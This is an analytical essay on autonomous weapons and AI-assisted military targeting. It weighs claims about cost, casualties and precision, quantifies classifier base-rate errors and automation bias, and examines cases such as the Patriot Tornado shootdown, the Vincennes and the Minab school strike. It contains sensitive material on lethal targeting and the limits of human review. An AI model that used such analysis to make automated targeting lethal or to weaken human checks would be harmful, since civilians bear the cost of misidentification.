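A person who arrives in the area will not necessarily become a casualty, since the weapon may find no target or strike far from them. The risk also depends on the type of target. A radar that is transmitting six hours after launch is still the kind of target the weapon was meant to hit, but its crew may have parked it beside a clinic. If the weapon attacks vehicles, the status of the target itself can change, because soldiers abandon tanks or surrender.

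If the weapon sends back pictures, an operator can look again and renew the judgement. The Harop does this, and its operator can call off an attack. Bode and Huelss cite media reports that Azerbaijan used a Harop in a deadly attack on a bus in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016, but do not establish whether a person or the weapon picked the bus.

Looking again takes staff time, so the fan-out formula applies here too. An operator who spends a minute on each of ten weapons in turn gets back to each after nine minutes. With sixty weapons, it takes 59 minutes. At the arrival rate in the table, the chance that no civilian has arrived since the last look is about 93 per cent with ten weapons and 61 per cent with sixty. Leaving each weapon alone for longer lets one person run more of them, but it also lets that person's last judgement about each one get older.

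If jamming cuts the link, the judgement keeps getting older until the weapon strikes, ends its search or runs out of fuel. Some proposals for regulation include a limit on search time, which would cap the judgement's age but leave unused some of the endurance that the force paid for.

### Money, recruits and casualties

Armed forces have long wanted to use fewer drone operators. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* notes that a single drone often needed several people to guide it, and that armed forces hoped to have one person guide several drones instead. How many staff this would save depends on how many other people the drones need.

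Keeping one seat filled at all hours takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before leave and training. Suppose a force keeps 60 drones in the air continuously and needs two people per drone for maintenance, data and analysis.

| Drones per operator | Operators | Support staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 | 120 | 372 |
| 10 | 25 | 120 | 145 |
| 60 | 4 | 120 | 124 |

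Increasing the number of drones per operator from one to ten saves 227 people, while increasing it from ten to sixty saves only 21 more and lengthens the time between human checks on each drone from nine minutes to 59. The support figure is an assumption, but the pattern is the same for any fixed number of support staff. Most of the saving is therefore available while a person still checks each drone fairly often.

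Support staff are easy to overlook when a developer advertises a single operator. More drones send back more footage for people to analyse, and engineers must keep retraining the drones' targeting software.

Bode and Huelss report that supporters of the cost argument expect autonomous weapons to be expensive to develop but cheaper than people in the long run. One reason is the care of veterans, which the US government expected to cost another $1 trillion by 2053. That is a strong reason to keep soldiers out of danger, but remotely piloted drones already do that. Letting a drone choose its own targets prevents few further injuries unless the pilot has to work near the front, as many do in Ukraine. The saving would also come decades later and in another department's budget, so an officer comparing the prices of two drones has little reason to count it.

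The argument that autonomy avoids casualties has the same limit. It is probably stronger politically than the cost argument, since the public cares about casualties too. Critics whom Bode and Huelss cite fear that governments will start wars more readily when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk. If so, a weapon could save lives in each operation but increase deaths overall. The same objection applies to remote control.

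A country short of recruits has the best case for automation, because it cannot fix the shortage by spending more on hiring. But it can begin with jobs that involve no decision to fire. South Korea has one of the world's lowest birth rates, and in July 2026 it chose an AI-enabled ground vehicle from Hanwha Aerospace. OECD's *South Korea Selects Hanwha Aerospace for Military AI Unmanned Ground Vehicle Project* (2026) lists the vehicle's tasks as logistics, reconnaissance and evacuating the wounded.

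## Precision and the identification of targets

Precision is the last of the four qualities that Bode and Huelss expect autonomy to improve. The word can refer to whether a weapon lands where its crew aimed it or to whether the person or object at the aim point is a lawful target. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, Suchman argues that the US military systematically conflates the two, and so treats evidence about a missile's accuracy as evidence about the choice of target.

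In the strike on the school in Minab, the weapons seem to have been accurate but the target misidentified. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) reports that the site had been a school for about ten years and that three missiles hit it in quick succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, and the second missile hit that room.

### Where the weapon lands

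Engineers express accuracy as circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half of all shots land. If the shots scatter evenly around the aim point in a normal distribution, the chance that one lands within a distance R is

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

With a circular error probable (CEP) of 10 m, half the shots land within 10 m, by definition. Halving the CEP to 5 m raises the chance of a shot landing within 10 m from 50 per cent to about 94 per cent (1 − 0.5⁴).

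| CEP | Chance that one shot lands within 10 m | Shots needed for a 90 per cent chance of at least one within 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.7% | 333 |
| 20 m | 16% | 14 |
| 10 m | 50% | 4 |
| 5 m | 94% | 1 |

The last column shows the humanitarian case for accuracy. A force that needs one shot instead of 14 fires much less explosive into the surrounding streets and can often use a smaller warhead.

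The formula does not depend on what is at the aim point. If a crew fires three shots, the chance that all three land within 10 m of that point is 82 per cent with a 5 m CEP and 12.5 per cent with a 10 m CEP. The greater accuracy is useful if the crew is aiming at a rocket launcher. If the crew is aiming at a school by mistake, the more accurate weapon is more dangerous to everyone inside, though still safer for people nearby.

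The formula also assumes the coordinates are right. If they are 30 m off, a weapon with a 5 m CEP will almost certainly miss its target and hit whatever is 30 m away. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map.

Accuracy gives a military little reason to automate the choice of target. A guided bomb flies the same path whether an officer or a program picked the coordinates. If weapons miss because of pilot error or a jammed radio link, onboard guidance can correct the problem after a person has chosen the target. Precision justifies removing that person only if the machine is better at identifying targets.

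### Who is at the aim point

Suppose that 10,000 people live in a district and 100 of them are lawful targets. A classifier finds 90 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It correctly flags 90 people and wrongly flags 495, so only about 15 per cent of the people it flags are lawful targets. Yet it classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 correctly, and its maker could truthfully advertise it as 95 per cent accurate.

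"Error rate" is therefore ambiguous. In this example, 5 per cent of the civilians are wrongly flagged, but 85 per cent of the flags are wrong. The 10 per cent error rate reported for Israel's Lavender system was the share of flags that were wrong.

A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a lawful target by 0.90/0.05, or 18. The odds in the district start at 1 to 99, so after a flag they are only 18 to 99. A flag from the same classifier is much more likely to be correct where lawful targets are common.

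| Setting | Lawful targets among 10,000 people | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City district | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Contested town | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| Front line that most civilians have left | 9,000 | 8,100 | 50 | 99% |

Further evidence can also make a weak flag more reliable. If the 585 people flagged in the city go through a second, independent check with the same error rates, 81 of the targets and about 25 of the civilians remain flagged, so 77 per cent of the remaining flags are correct. A third check raises the share to 98 per cent, but by then the checks have missed 27 of the 100 targets. A staff whose commander judges it by the length of its target list therefore has a reason to stop after one check.

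The checks must also be independent. If two programs both analyse phone records, both may misidentify a civilian who borrows a fighter's phone, so the second adds almost nothing. Just Security similarly argues that the legal review of the Minab strike would not have caught the error if it relied on the same outdated classification. A recent photograph could have helped. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes a satellite image, taken three months before the strike, showing people in front of the school.

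The choice of what a classifier detects matters as much as its accuracy. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) notes that in failed states and civil wars, civilians and fighters may look the same and carry the same arms. Suppose the classifier in the city detects rifles, and that 2,000 of the 9,900 civilians carry one, as do all 100 fighters. With the same error rates, it flags 90 fighters, 1,800 armed civilians and 395 unarmed ones. Fewer than 4 per cent of the flags are correct, although the software detects rifles as accurately as before.

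The rarity of terrorism also makes such software harder to build. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, told a conference in 2017 that algorithms needed millions of examples to learn from, and that these were hard to get for terrorism because it was so rare. He said traffic was far easier because it happens every day.

### Clutter, disguise and decoys

Machines have learned to recognise military equipment faster than some critics expected. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), the roboticist Noel Sharkey wrote that they might achieve limited visual discrimination, in narrowly constrained circumstances, within fifty years. Eleven years later, Ukrainian developers confirmed that their drones could identify and attack 64 types of Russian military object without an operator, according to Suchman's essay *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”* in Issues in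 Science and Technology. This figure counts categories and does not measure how often the drones are right. Suchman adds that neither the Pentagon nor allied militaries publish the details outsiders would need to assess their targeting systems.

Without such data, the evidence on cluttered settings consists mostly of known weaknesses. Wood, who defends autonomous weapons, accepts that anti-tank systems which detect engine noise or ground vibration could attack farm or construction machinery. He also notes that both Russia and Ukraine have used civilian vehicles for supply runs, medical evacuation and assaults. Software can correctly recognise a van without determining whether it is carrying ammunition or a wounded man.

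Recognition software also works less well in surroundings that differ from its training images. Suchman describes how developers trained an early version of Maven on some 150,000 hand-labelled images in 38 categories, using archived drone video from the Middle East. The general in charge said they had to rework the algorithms because the trial area looked different. The software has changed a lot since then, but each new theatre poses the same problem.

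An enemy can deliberately make targets harder to identify. A decoy tank wastes a missile, but a fighter in civilian clothes shifts the risk onto civilians, because a classifier loose enough to detect him will also flag people who resemble him. Facial recognition may not solve this problem. Clearview AI, which claims to hold 2 billion images from Russian social media, has offered its system to Ukraine, but Wood and colleagues find its reliability unclear. Even if such a system wrongly matched only one image in a million, a search of 2 billion images would return about 2,000 wrong matches. Sharkey also mentions a simple countermeasure, the hoods that British teenagers wear to defeat surveillance cameras.

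People also misread these scenes. In 2010 American forces killed 23 unarmed Afghans in Uruzgan after drone crews, analysts and ground troops together mistook them for a threat. Suchman acknowledges that such cases can support automation, but she considers it indefensible to think that anyone could specify such situations in an algorithm. Her cases show that identification is hard for everyone, but establishing that machines would do worse than people would require testing both on the same footage.

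The case for using software is stronger when it looks for reasons not to fire, because a false alarm then takes up an analyst's time instead of killing someone. If software wrongly questioned 5 per cent of 13,000 targets, analysts would have to recheck 650. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures after the Minab strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. But having the software is not enough. Kalinin's *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026), a Russian-language account of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the Pentagon used Maven in the Minab strike along with outdated data and satellite images.

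### Could machines fight more humanely?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known argument that machines could behave better than soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he does not expect machines to be perfect, but argues that soldiers set a low standard. In a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office, about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines in Iraq said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Seventeen per cent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. The survey is good evidence of human failings, but it did not measure how often troops shot the wrong person or compare troops with machines.

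Arkin gives six reasons to expect machines to do better. The first is that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. In IEEE Spectrum he adds that machines can take on risk for the sake of noncombatants, which some soldiers find hard. This is probably his best point, since a frightened soldier has a strong reason to shoot early. But a remotely controlled robot has the same advantage. A robot's caution also depends on its owners, since a force short of robots could set them to shoot first.

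Another proposed way to improve target identification is to use better sensors, such as radar that sees through walls. Sharkey replies that sensors may reveal that something is human but little else. He cites the Harpy, which cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft site from one on the roof of a school. Wood answers that combining radar, sound and heat sensors greatly reduces attacks on civilian objects. That is plausible for tanks, which have distinctive signatures, but a civilian and a fighter out of uniform give off the same heat.

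Arkin's third reason is that machines have no anger or fear to cloud their judgement. In the survey, angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants. Sharkey objects that a landmine and his washing machine are also free of fear. Arkin's own reasons why civilians die in war include that killing them can be strategically useful or remove potential future fighters. Such killings are often policy rather than outbursts, and an obedient machine would carry them out. Arkin recognises part of the problem in *Military robotics and the robotics community’s responsibility*, where he notes that armed forces may be reluctant to let robots refuse orders.

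The fourth reason concerns scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already expect. Arkin cites it as one likely reason for the Vincennes crew's mistake. Software doesn't experience stress, but its output can reflect expectations built into its data. Just Security warns that if Maven took in the Minab school's old military label unchecked, it may have lent the mistake a "false aura of analytical confidence".

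Arkin also expects machines to combine more information before firing than any person could, and to do it faster. Suchman objects that enthusiasts treat speed as a proxy for validity. A program that checks imagery, maps and school websites in a second could catch errors that a tired analyst misses, but if its sources are all copies of the same wrong file, it will repeat the error sooner.

Finally, robots working beside soldiers could record and report abuses, and their presence might deter some. This is attractive because 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines in the survey did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. But robots could record and report abuses without being armed.

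None of the six reasons solves the main technical problem, which is distinguishing combatants from noncombatants. Arkin designed software to restrain a robot's use of force, but Sharkey objects that it relies on other systems, not yet built, to identify combatants. Arkin himself lists better discrimination between the two groups among his "daunting problems". Sharkey doubts that programmers can supply it, because the law gives them no usable definition of a civilian. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant.

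Wood replies that a weapon may not need the definition. It could treat each person as a civilian until that person does something recognisable, such as pointing a rifle at friendly troops. In the city of 10,000, that rule would spare nearly all of the 495 people whom the classifier wrongly flagged. Wood admits that it would also miss many real participants, including lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by phone and people who lay bombs. A force that judges itself by its target count might loosen the rule because it would produce fewer targets.

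Arkin later narrowed his proposal to high-intensity wars between states and to specialised missions such as room clearing, countersniper work and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. In most of these settings, lawful targets are common or civilians are few, so a system's identification of a target is more likely to be correct. Room clearing is an odd choice because families may be inside.

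In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow thinks the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have acknowledged, but he objects that it still fails to respect the humanity of the enemy, a problem that better target recognition cannot fix. He concedes that the strongest form of his argument requires treating the robot itself as the killer. Wood rejects that view because he thinks the machine only executes a process that a person started.

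In their 2017 essay, Bode and Huelss called the ethical superiority of autonomous weapons "still hypothetical" and warned that merely presuming it could encourage armed forces to build them as "better soldiers". Evidence of superiority would have to come from trials or combat, and armed forces can order the weapons long before they have it.

### Harm per strike and the number of strikes

Total civilian harm is the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm per strike. Precision can lower the average harm per strike, but if it makes commanders more willing to strike, it raises the number of strikes.

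Wood describes a case in which an enemy headquarters in a city has between five and ten civilians inside. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill all the soldiers, but also three to five civilians, because it mistakes brooms for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Despite these errors, the drone would do less harm than the bomb, which cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians at all.

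At the middle of each range, the bomb kills 7.5 civilians per strike and the drone kills four. A hundred bombings would therefore kill as many civilians as about 188 drone attacks, so the drone reduces total harm unless the force strikes at least 88 per cent more often. It might well do so, because a limit on expected civilian deaths can rule out the bomb but allow the drone. If the limit is five, each drone attack that commanders could not have made with the bomb adds four deaths to the total.

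Sharkey treats choosing a munition as the easy part of this problem and deciding whether to attack at all as the hard part. Software can help choose a munition that kills 50 children at a nearby school instead of 200, but a more precise weapon also makes it easier to decide to attack. *Killing Made Easy* (Sharkey, 2012) traces a long history in which weapons with greater reach, from stones to missiles, made killing easier. This history suggests a tendency, but it does not measure how many extra attacks a given gain in precision produces.

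The available data rarely separate the two factors. Suchman uses the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's figures on known American drone strikes in Pakistan, which killed 3,341 people between 2004 and 2015.

| Category | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-value targets | 52 | 1.6% |
| Children | 190 | 5.7% |
| Other identified civilians | 534 | 16% |
| Everyone else | 2,565 | 76.7% |

Civilians made up between 22 and 98 per cent of the dead, depending on who the people in the last row were. In 2012 the White House adviser John Brennan suggested that no earlier weapon had distinguished better between terrorists and innocent civilians. However accurate the missiles were, the figures can neither confirm nor refute his suggestion, because they include no comparison with other weapons.

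*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The rise in deaths seriously challenges the claim that AI makes war cleaner, but the total alone cannot show whether each strike became more dangerous to civilians. If a force goes from 1,000 strikes that kill 100 civilians to 5,000 that kill 300, deaths triple while deaths per strike fall from 0.10 to 0.06. The war may also have intensified for reasons unrelated to software.

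The strike totals that officials announced for the Iran campaign give the number of targets hit but not the share that were misidentified. If staffs misidentified one target in a thousand, 13 of the 13,000 would have been wrong, and a single mistake can kill many people, as it did at Minab. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told *Newsweek* that forces use AI targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). This is his judgement rather than a measured finding, but it is consistent with the military's practice of reporting progress by the number of targets struck.

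Planning files could provide better evidence. American staffs estimate civilian casualties before they attack, so their records may include cases in which a commander rejected a large bomb and then approved a more precise weapon against the same target. Counting those cases would give a minimum number of strikes that precision made acceptable. Comparing the estimates with the actual deaths would show how often the staffs were wrong about who was there.

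## What human supervisors can still do

Armed forces usually rely on a human reviewer to catch misidentified targets before anyone fires on them. An organisation chart can show that this check exists, but its value depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and is wrong about 50 of them, or 5 per cent. A reviewer who misses one error in five lets 10 through, or 1 per cent of all the recommendations, while one who misses four in five lets 40 through, or 4 per cent, which is little better than no review.

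In general, if the machine errs in a share e of cases and the reviewer misses a share m of those errors, uncaught errors make up e × m of all cases. But reviewers also reject correct recommendations. The careful reviewer catches 40 errors, so the total number of mistakes falls only if they wrongly reject fewer than 40 of the 950 correct recommendations. The careless reviewer catches 10, so the total falls only if they wrongly reject fewer than 10. These mistakes also differ in severity, since rejecting a valid target usually means a missed opportunity, while approving a strike on a school can kill the people inside.

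Supervisors who rely too much on a machine, a tendency called automation bias, let more of its errors through. Those with algorithm aversion reject a machine's output even though it is more reliable than the alternative, so they reject more correct outputs.

### Time, information, understanding and authority

To correct a machine, a supervisor needs time to look, information from another source, enough understanding of the system to know when it tends to fail, and the authority to refuse. Changes made to improve efficiency can remove any of these.

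Time is the easiest thing for supervisors to lose, because a staff that raises its daily target count without adding reviewers shortens every review. Merging all sensors into one display saves clerical work, but it can leave the supervisor with nothing to check the display against. Huelss (2019), in *Deciding on Appropriate Use of Force*, argues that people who operate jets, drones and missiles often fail to exert meaningful control because they "lack an external basis to doubt" what the system displays. When engineers update the software every few weeks to keep up with the enemy's decoys, an operator who has learned the weaknesses of one version may know little about those of the next.

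Human supervisors can keep the formal authority to refuse a target even as refusing becomes harder. If a force extended the Pentagon's "risk of inaction" rule from counter-drone requests to proposed targets, reviewers would have to explain refusals but not approvals.

More human intervention can sometimes make outcomes worse. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn concludes that merely placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. But a catapult launch is much the same every time, and everyone on deck can see at once whether it worked, whereas a targeting staff may not learn for weeks,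 or ever, that it chose the wrong building.

### Patriot in 2003

Early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent the object an electronic query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The object was a British Tornado jet returning to base, and their missile killed both men aboard.

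The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many causes. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of only those Iraq was known to have, so a jet descending to land could meet them. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, the battery could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

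The crew therefore had little time, no independent information and limited understanding. The inquiry considered them fully trained, but their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms, and had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

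Another Patriot crew later shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces both incidents to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training never covered this. Over 25 years, the Army had turned Patriot's operators into supervisors of an automatic system, yet it still trained them through routine drills and often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Hawley, who worked at the Army Research Laboratory, adds that the Army's inquiry considered the system too lethal for crews with such limited training.

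The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks, which did not happen. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have shown crews about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. An operator who trusted every missile classification would have been wrong nearly a third of the time.

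American Patriot units fired on 11 tracks, two of which were friendly jets. Those two made up 18 per cent of engagements, but only about one in 20,000 sorties. The inquiries studied the occasions when crews fired, so they do not show how often crews correctly ignored a false missile track. They also do not show that slower crews would have done better overall. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and a more hesitant crew might have let a missile through.

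The Tornado case shows that human approval can add almost nothing. Huelss notes that the Army cleared the crew of wrongdoing because they had followed procedure. He infers that the procedure had come to define how much human control was acceptable, as he and Bode expect procedural norms to do.

### USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf with about 290 people on board. Unlike Patriot's software, the ship's Aegis system recorded the aircraft's movements correctly. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the flight from the ship's data tapes. The times in the table are approximate.

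| Minutes after detection | What the instruments showed | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An aircraft 87 km away, leaving an airfield that airliners and fighters shared | Treated it as unidentified and assumed hostile |
| 3 | A momentary military transponder code, and otherwise a civilian one | Announced an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 4 | The aircraft 52 km away and approaching | The captain planned to fire at 37 km unless it turned |
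| 5 | The aircraft climbing through 3,000 m | The captain held fire at 37 km |
| 6 | The aircraft still climbing | A crewman reported a rapid descent, and the captain decided to fire |
| 7 | Missiles hitting the aircraft at 4,100 m, 15 km from the ship | |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. The operator had set the identification equipment to query the area around the airfield and had to adjust the range by hand to follow the airliner. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the equipment may have picked up a military plane on the ground. The false report of a descent is harder to explain, because the crewman who made it had a readout that would have shown the aircraft climbing. A Navy medical team suggested scenario fulfilment, the tendency under stress to see what one expects. The crew had reason to expect an attack because Iran had just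 moved F-14s to the airfield and intelligence had warned of trouble over the holiday weekend.

The officer advising the captain on air defence passed on a report that the aircraft was descending without checking the readout in front of him. The captain was busy with a gun battle against Iranian boats, and the ship's large displays could not show altitude in real time. He first heard of the possible threat about four minutes before he decided to fire, but General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, estimated that he actually had less than a minute to decide.

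The Vincennes crew trusted one misleading electronic signal and overlooked correct altitude data. Kahn and colleagues, whose West Point experiment is described below, cite the incident as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this. The investigation does not support that description. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft and that this decision was still left to people, so the crew did not overrule a correct identification.

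It is also uncertain whether reading the altitude correctly would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was approaching, had not answered repeated warnings and was low enough to attack even while climbing. The case shows that accurate data is useless if nobody reads it, but it does not show that a machine would have decided better. An automatic mode limited to objects faster than 250 m/s would have spared the airliner, which was flying at about 195 m/s, but it would also have ignored an F-14 at patrol speed.

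### How often people follow wrong advice

Experiments can show how often supervisors get it right, which inquiries cannot do because they start from disasters. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds, they had ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds to judge a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had finished its testing and training.

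People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with some background in AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. These rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean better judgement. Among people who had done badly during practice, however, the share of changes that were corrections rose with AI background, from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

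Members of the public found the task hard. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their first guess to an adviser's answer.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They measured automation bias by counting how often people changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to settle the answer.

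| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The adjusted figures account for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Their 95 per cent ranges, 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians and 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets, do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when an adviser was described as fully tested rather than still in training, a distinction that made almost no difference to civilians.

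These percentages understate the share of the machine's errors that a reviewer would miss, because they leave out people who made the same mistake from the start. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, cadets would have been wrong at the outset 23 per cent of the time and switched from a right answer to the machine's wrong one another 8 per cent. They would therefore have missed about 31 per cent of the machine's errors, and the civilians about 66 per cent. With a machine that errs 5 per cent of the time, 1.6 per cent of answers would still be wrong after review by cadets and 3.3 per cent after review by civilians. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that most of the missed errors came from poor aircraft recognition, not from deference to the machine.

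Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the civilians', which would mean that both groups often reject good advice. These figures are probably far too high. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four out of nine of these came with AI advice. That makes about 524 rounds with advice, close to the 516 in the results. The count of averse rounds therefore seems to include every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the advice confirmed a cadet's correct first answer and the cadet kept it.

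The cadets' survey results may not carry over to officers in combat. The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit, looked at still pictures, and harmed nobody if they were wrong. An officer on a targeting staff may be tired, may have a commander who wants the target, and may have seen the software be right several hundred times that week. The comparison with civilians also can't establish that military training made the difference, because West Point selects its students and the civilians took the test three years earlier.

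People defer much more when they can no longer check the evidence. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as containing either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which mark it had carried before deciding whether to launch a missile. A humanlike robot, which had told them it could be wrong, agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. Those who changed their answer had been less sure of it than those who kept theirs. The task resembles the position of a supervisor who has seen the evidence briefly and cannot call it up again, though Holbrook and colleagues did not intend it to model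 real targeting.

Supervisors may instead distrust a machine's advice on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a machine could understand right and wrong, and none mentioned following it blindly. These were self-reports, though, and few people would describe their own reasoning as blind. A supervisor could also distrust a machine's moral judgment and still accept its identification of a building as a barracks.

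### What time pressure changes

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The faces stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time, which meant it was wrong on six of the 78 pairs.

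The system's help made people more accurate at every speed, and most of all when they had the least time. But they were still less accurate on average than the system alone, and when its verdict was wrong, it made them less accurate at every speed. Like the careless reviewer, they rejected more correct verdicts than wrong ones. An earlier version of the experiment with easier faces showed the same pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant.

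Results from other tasks are mixed. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy was 90.4 per cent under low time pressure and 83.7 per cent under high, mostly because hurried participants missed more target items. Accuracy was slightly lower with an automated aid (86.3 per cent) than without one (88.3 per cent). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who judged tissue samples with AI advice. In 560 assessments, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement 38 times (about 7 per cent), and good advice led them to correct a wrong one 29 times. Time pressure did not change how often they gave in to wrong advice, but it made the resulting errors larger.

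Time pressure thus seems to impair people's own judgement more consistently than it increases their deference to machines. Relying on a good machine may then be sensible, and the face-matching results support that. But a force can also create its own evidence for automation by cutting each review to a few seconds and then comparing the reviewer with the software. The reviewer will do badly, partly because of the cut.

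### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Training has the most evidence behind it, though its content matters. The cadets' results are encouraging, and in the nine-country survey the people with the strongest AI background used advice better. But the same survey suggests that a short introduction could do harm by making people who know little about AI overconfident. The Patriot crews were trained extensively, but mostly in routines. Training people to recognize aircraft might help more than teaching them about AI, because many of the errors people missed in the West Point test seem to have come from their own misidentifications.

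A second source of information would probably have saved the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's inquiry thought that a crew with the wider air picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft, even one with a broken transponder. A second reviewer, like a second program, has to judge independently. Two careful reviewers who each miss one error in five would together miss one in 25, reducing the 5 per cent error rate to 0.2 per cent. Two careless reviewers who each miss four in five would reduce it only to 3.2 per cent. On the Vincennes, three other members of the watch supported the report of a descent, but the investigators could not tell whether they had done so independently.

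The Tornado shootdown is also the best case for forced delay, because a pause would probably have let the software correct itself. The captain of the Vincennes, though, held fire for longer than his adviser wanted, and received a false report during the extra time. Waiting helps when better information is coming and somebody will look at it, but it can be fatal against a real missile. For buildings and other fixed targets, waiting has little effect on the pace of strikes, because the pauses for different targets can overlap. If staffs had to wait ten minutes after approving each target and then check it again, the first strike would be ten minutes later, but the daily total would not fall much, provided there were enough people for the second check.

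The popular proposal that supervisors record their own judgement before seeing the machine's is not enough on its own. In the aircraft, face-matching and drone-strike experiments, many people who had already given a correct answer abandoned it after seeing the machine's advice. Recording a judgement first may still help, since none of these experiments included a comparison group that saw the advice first.

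The evidence for making disagreement easy is more direct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed annotations suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. This supports Talbert's proposal that questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it. A form that requires a written reason for each refusal would make refusing harder than approving, unless approvals needed one too.

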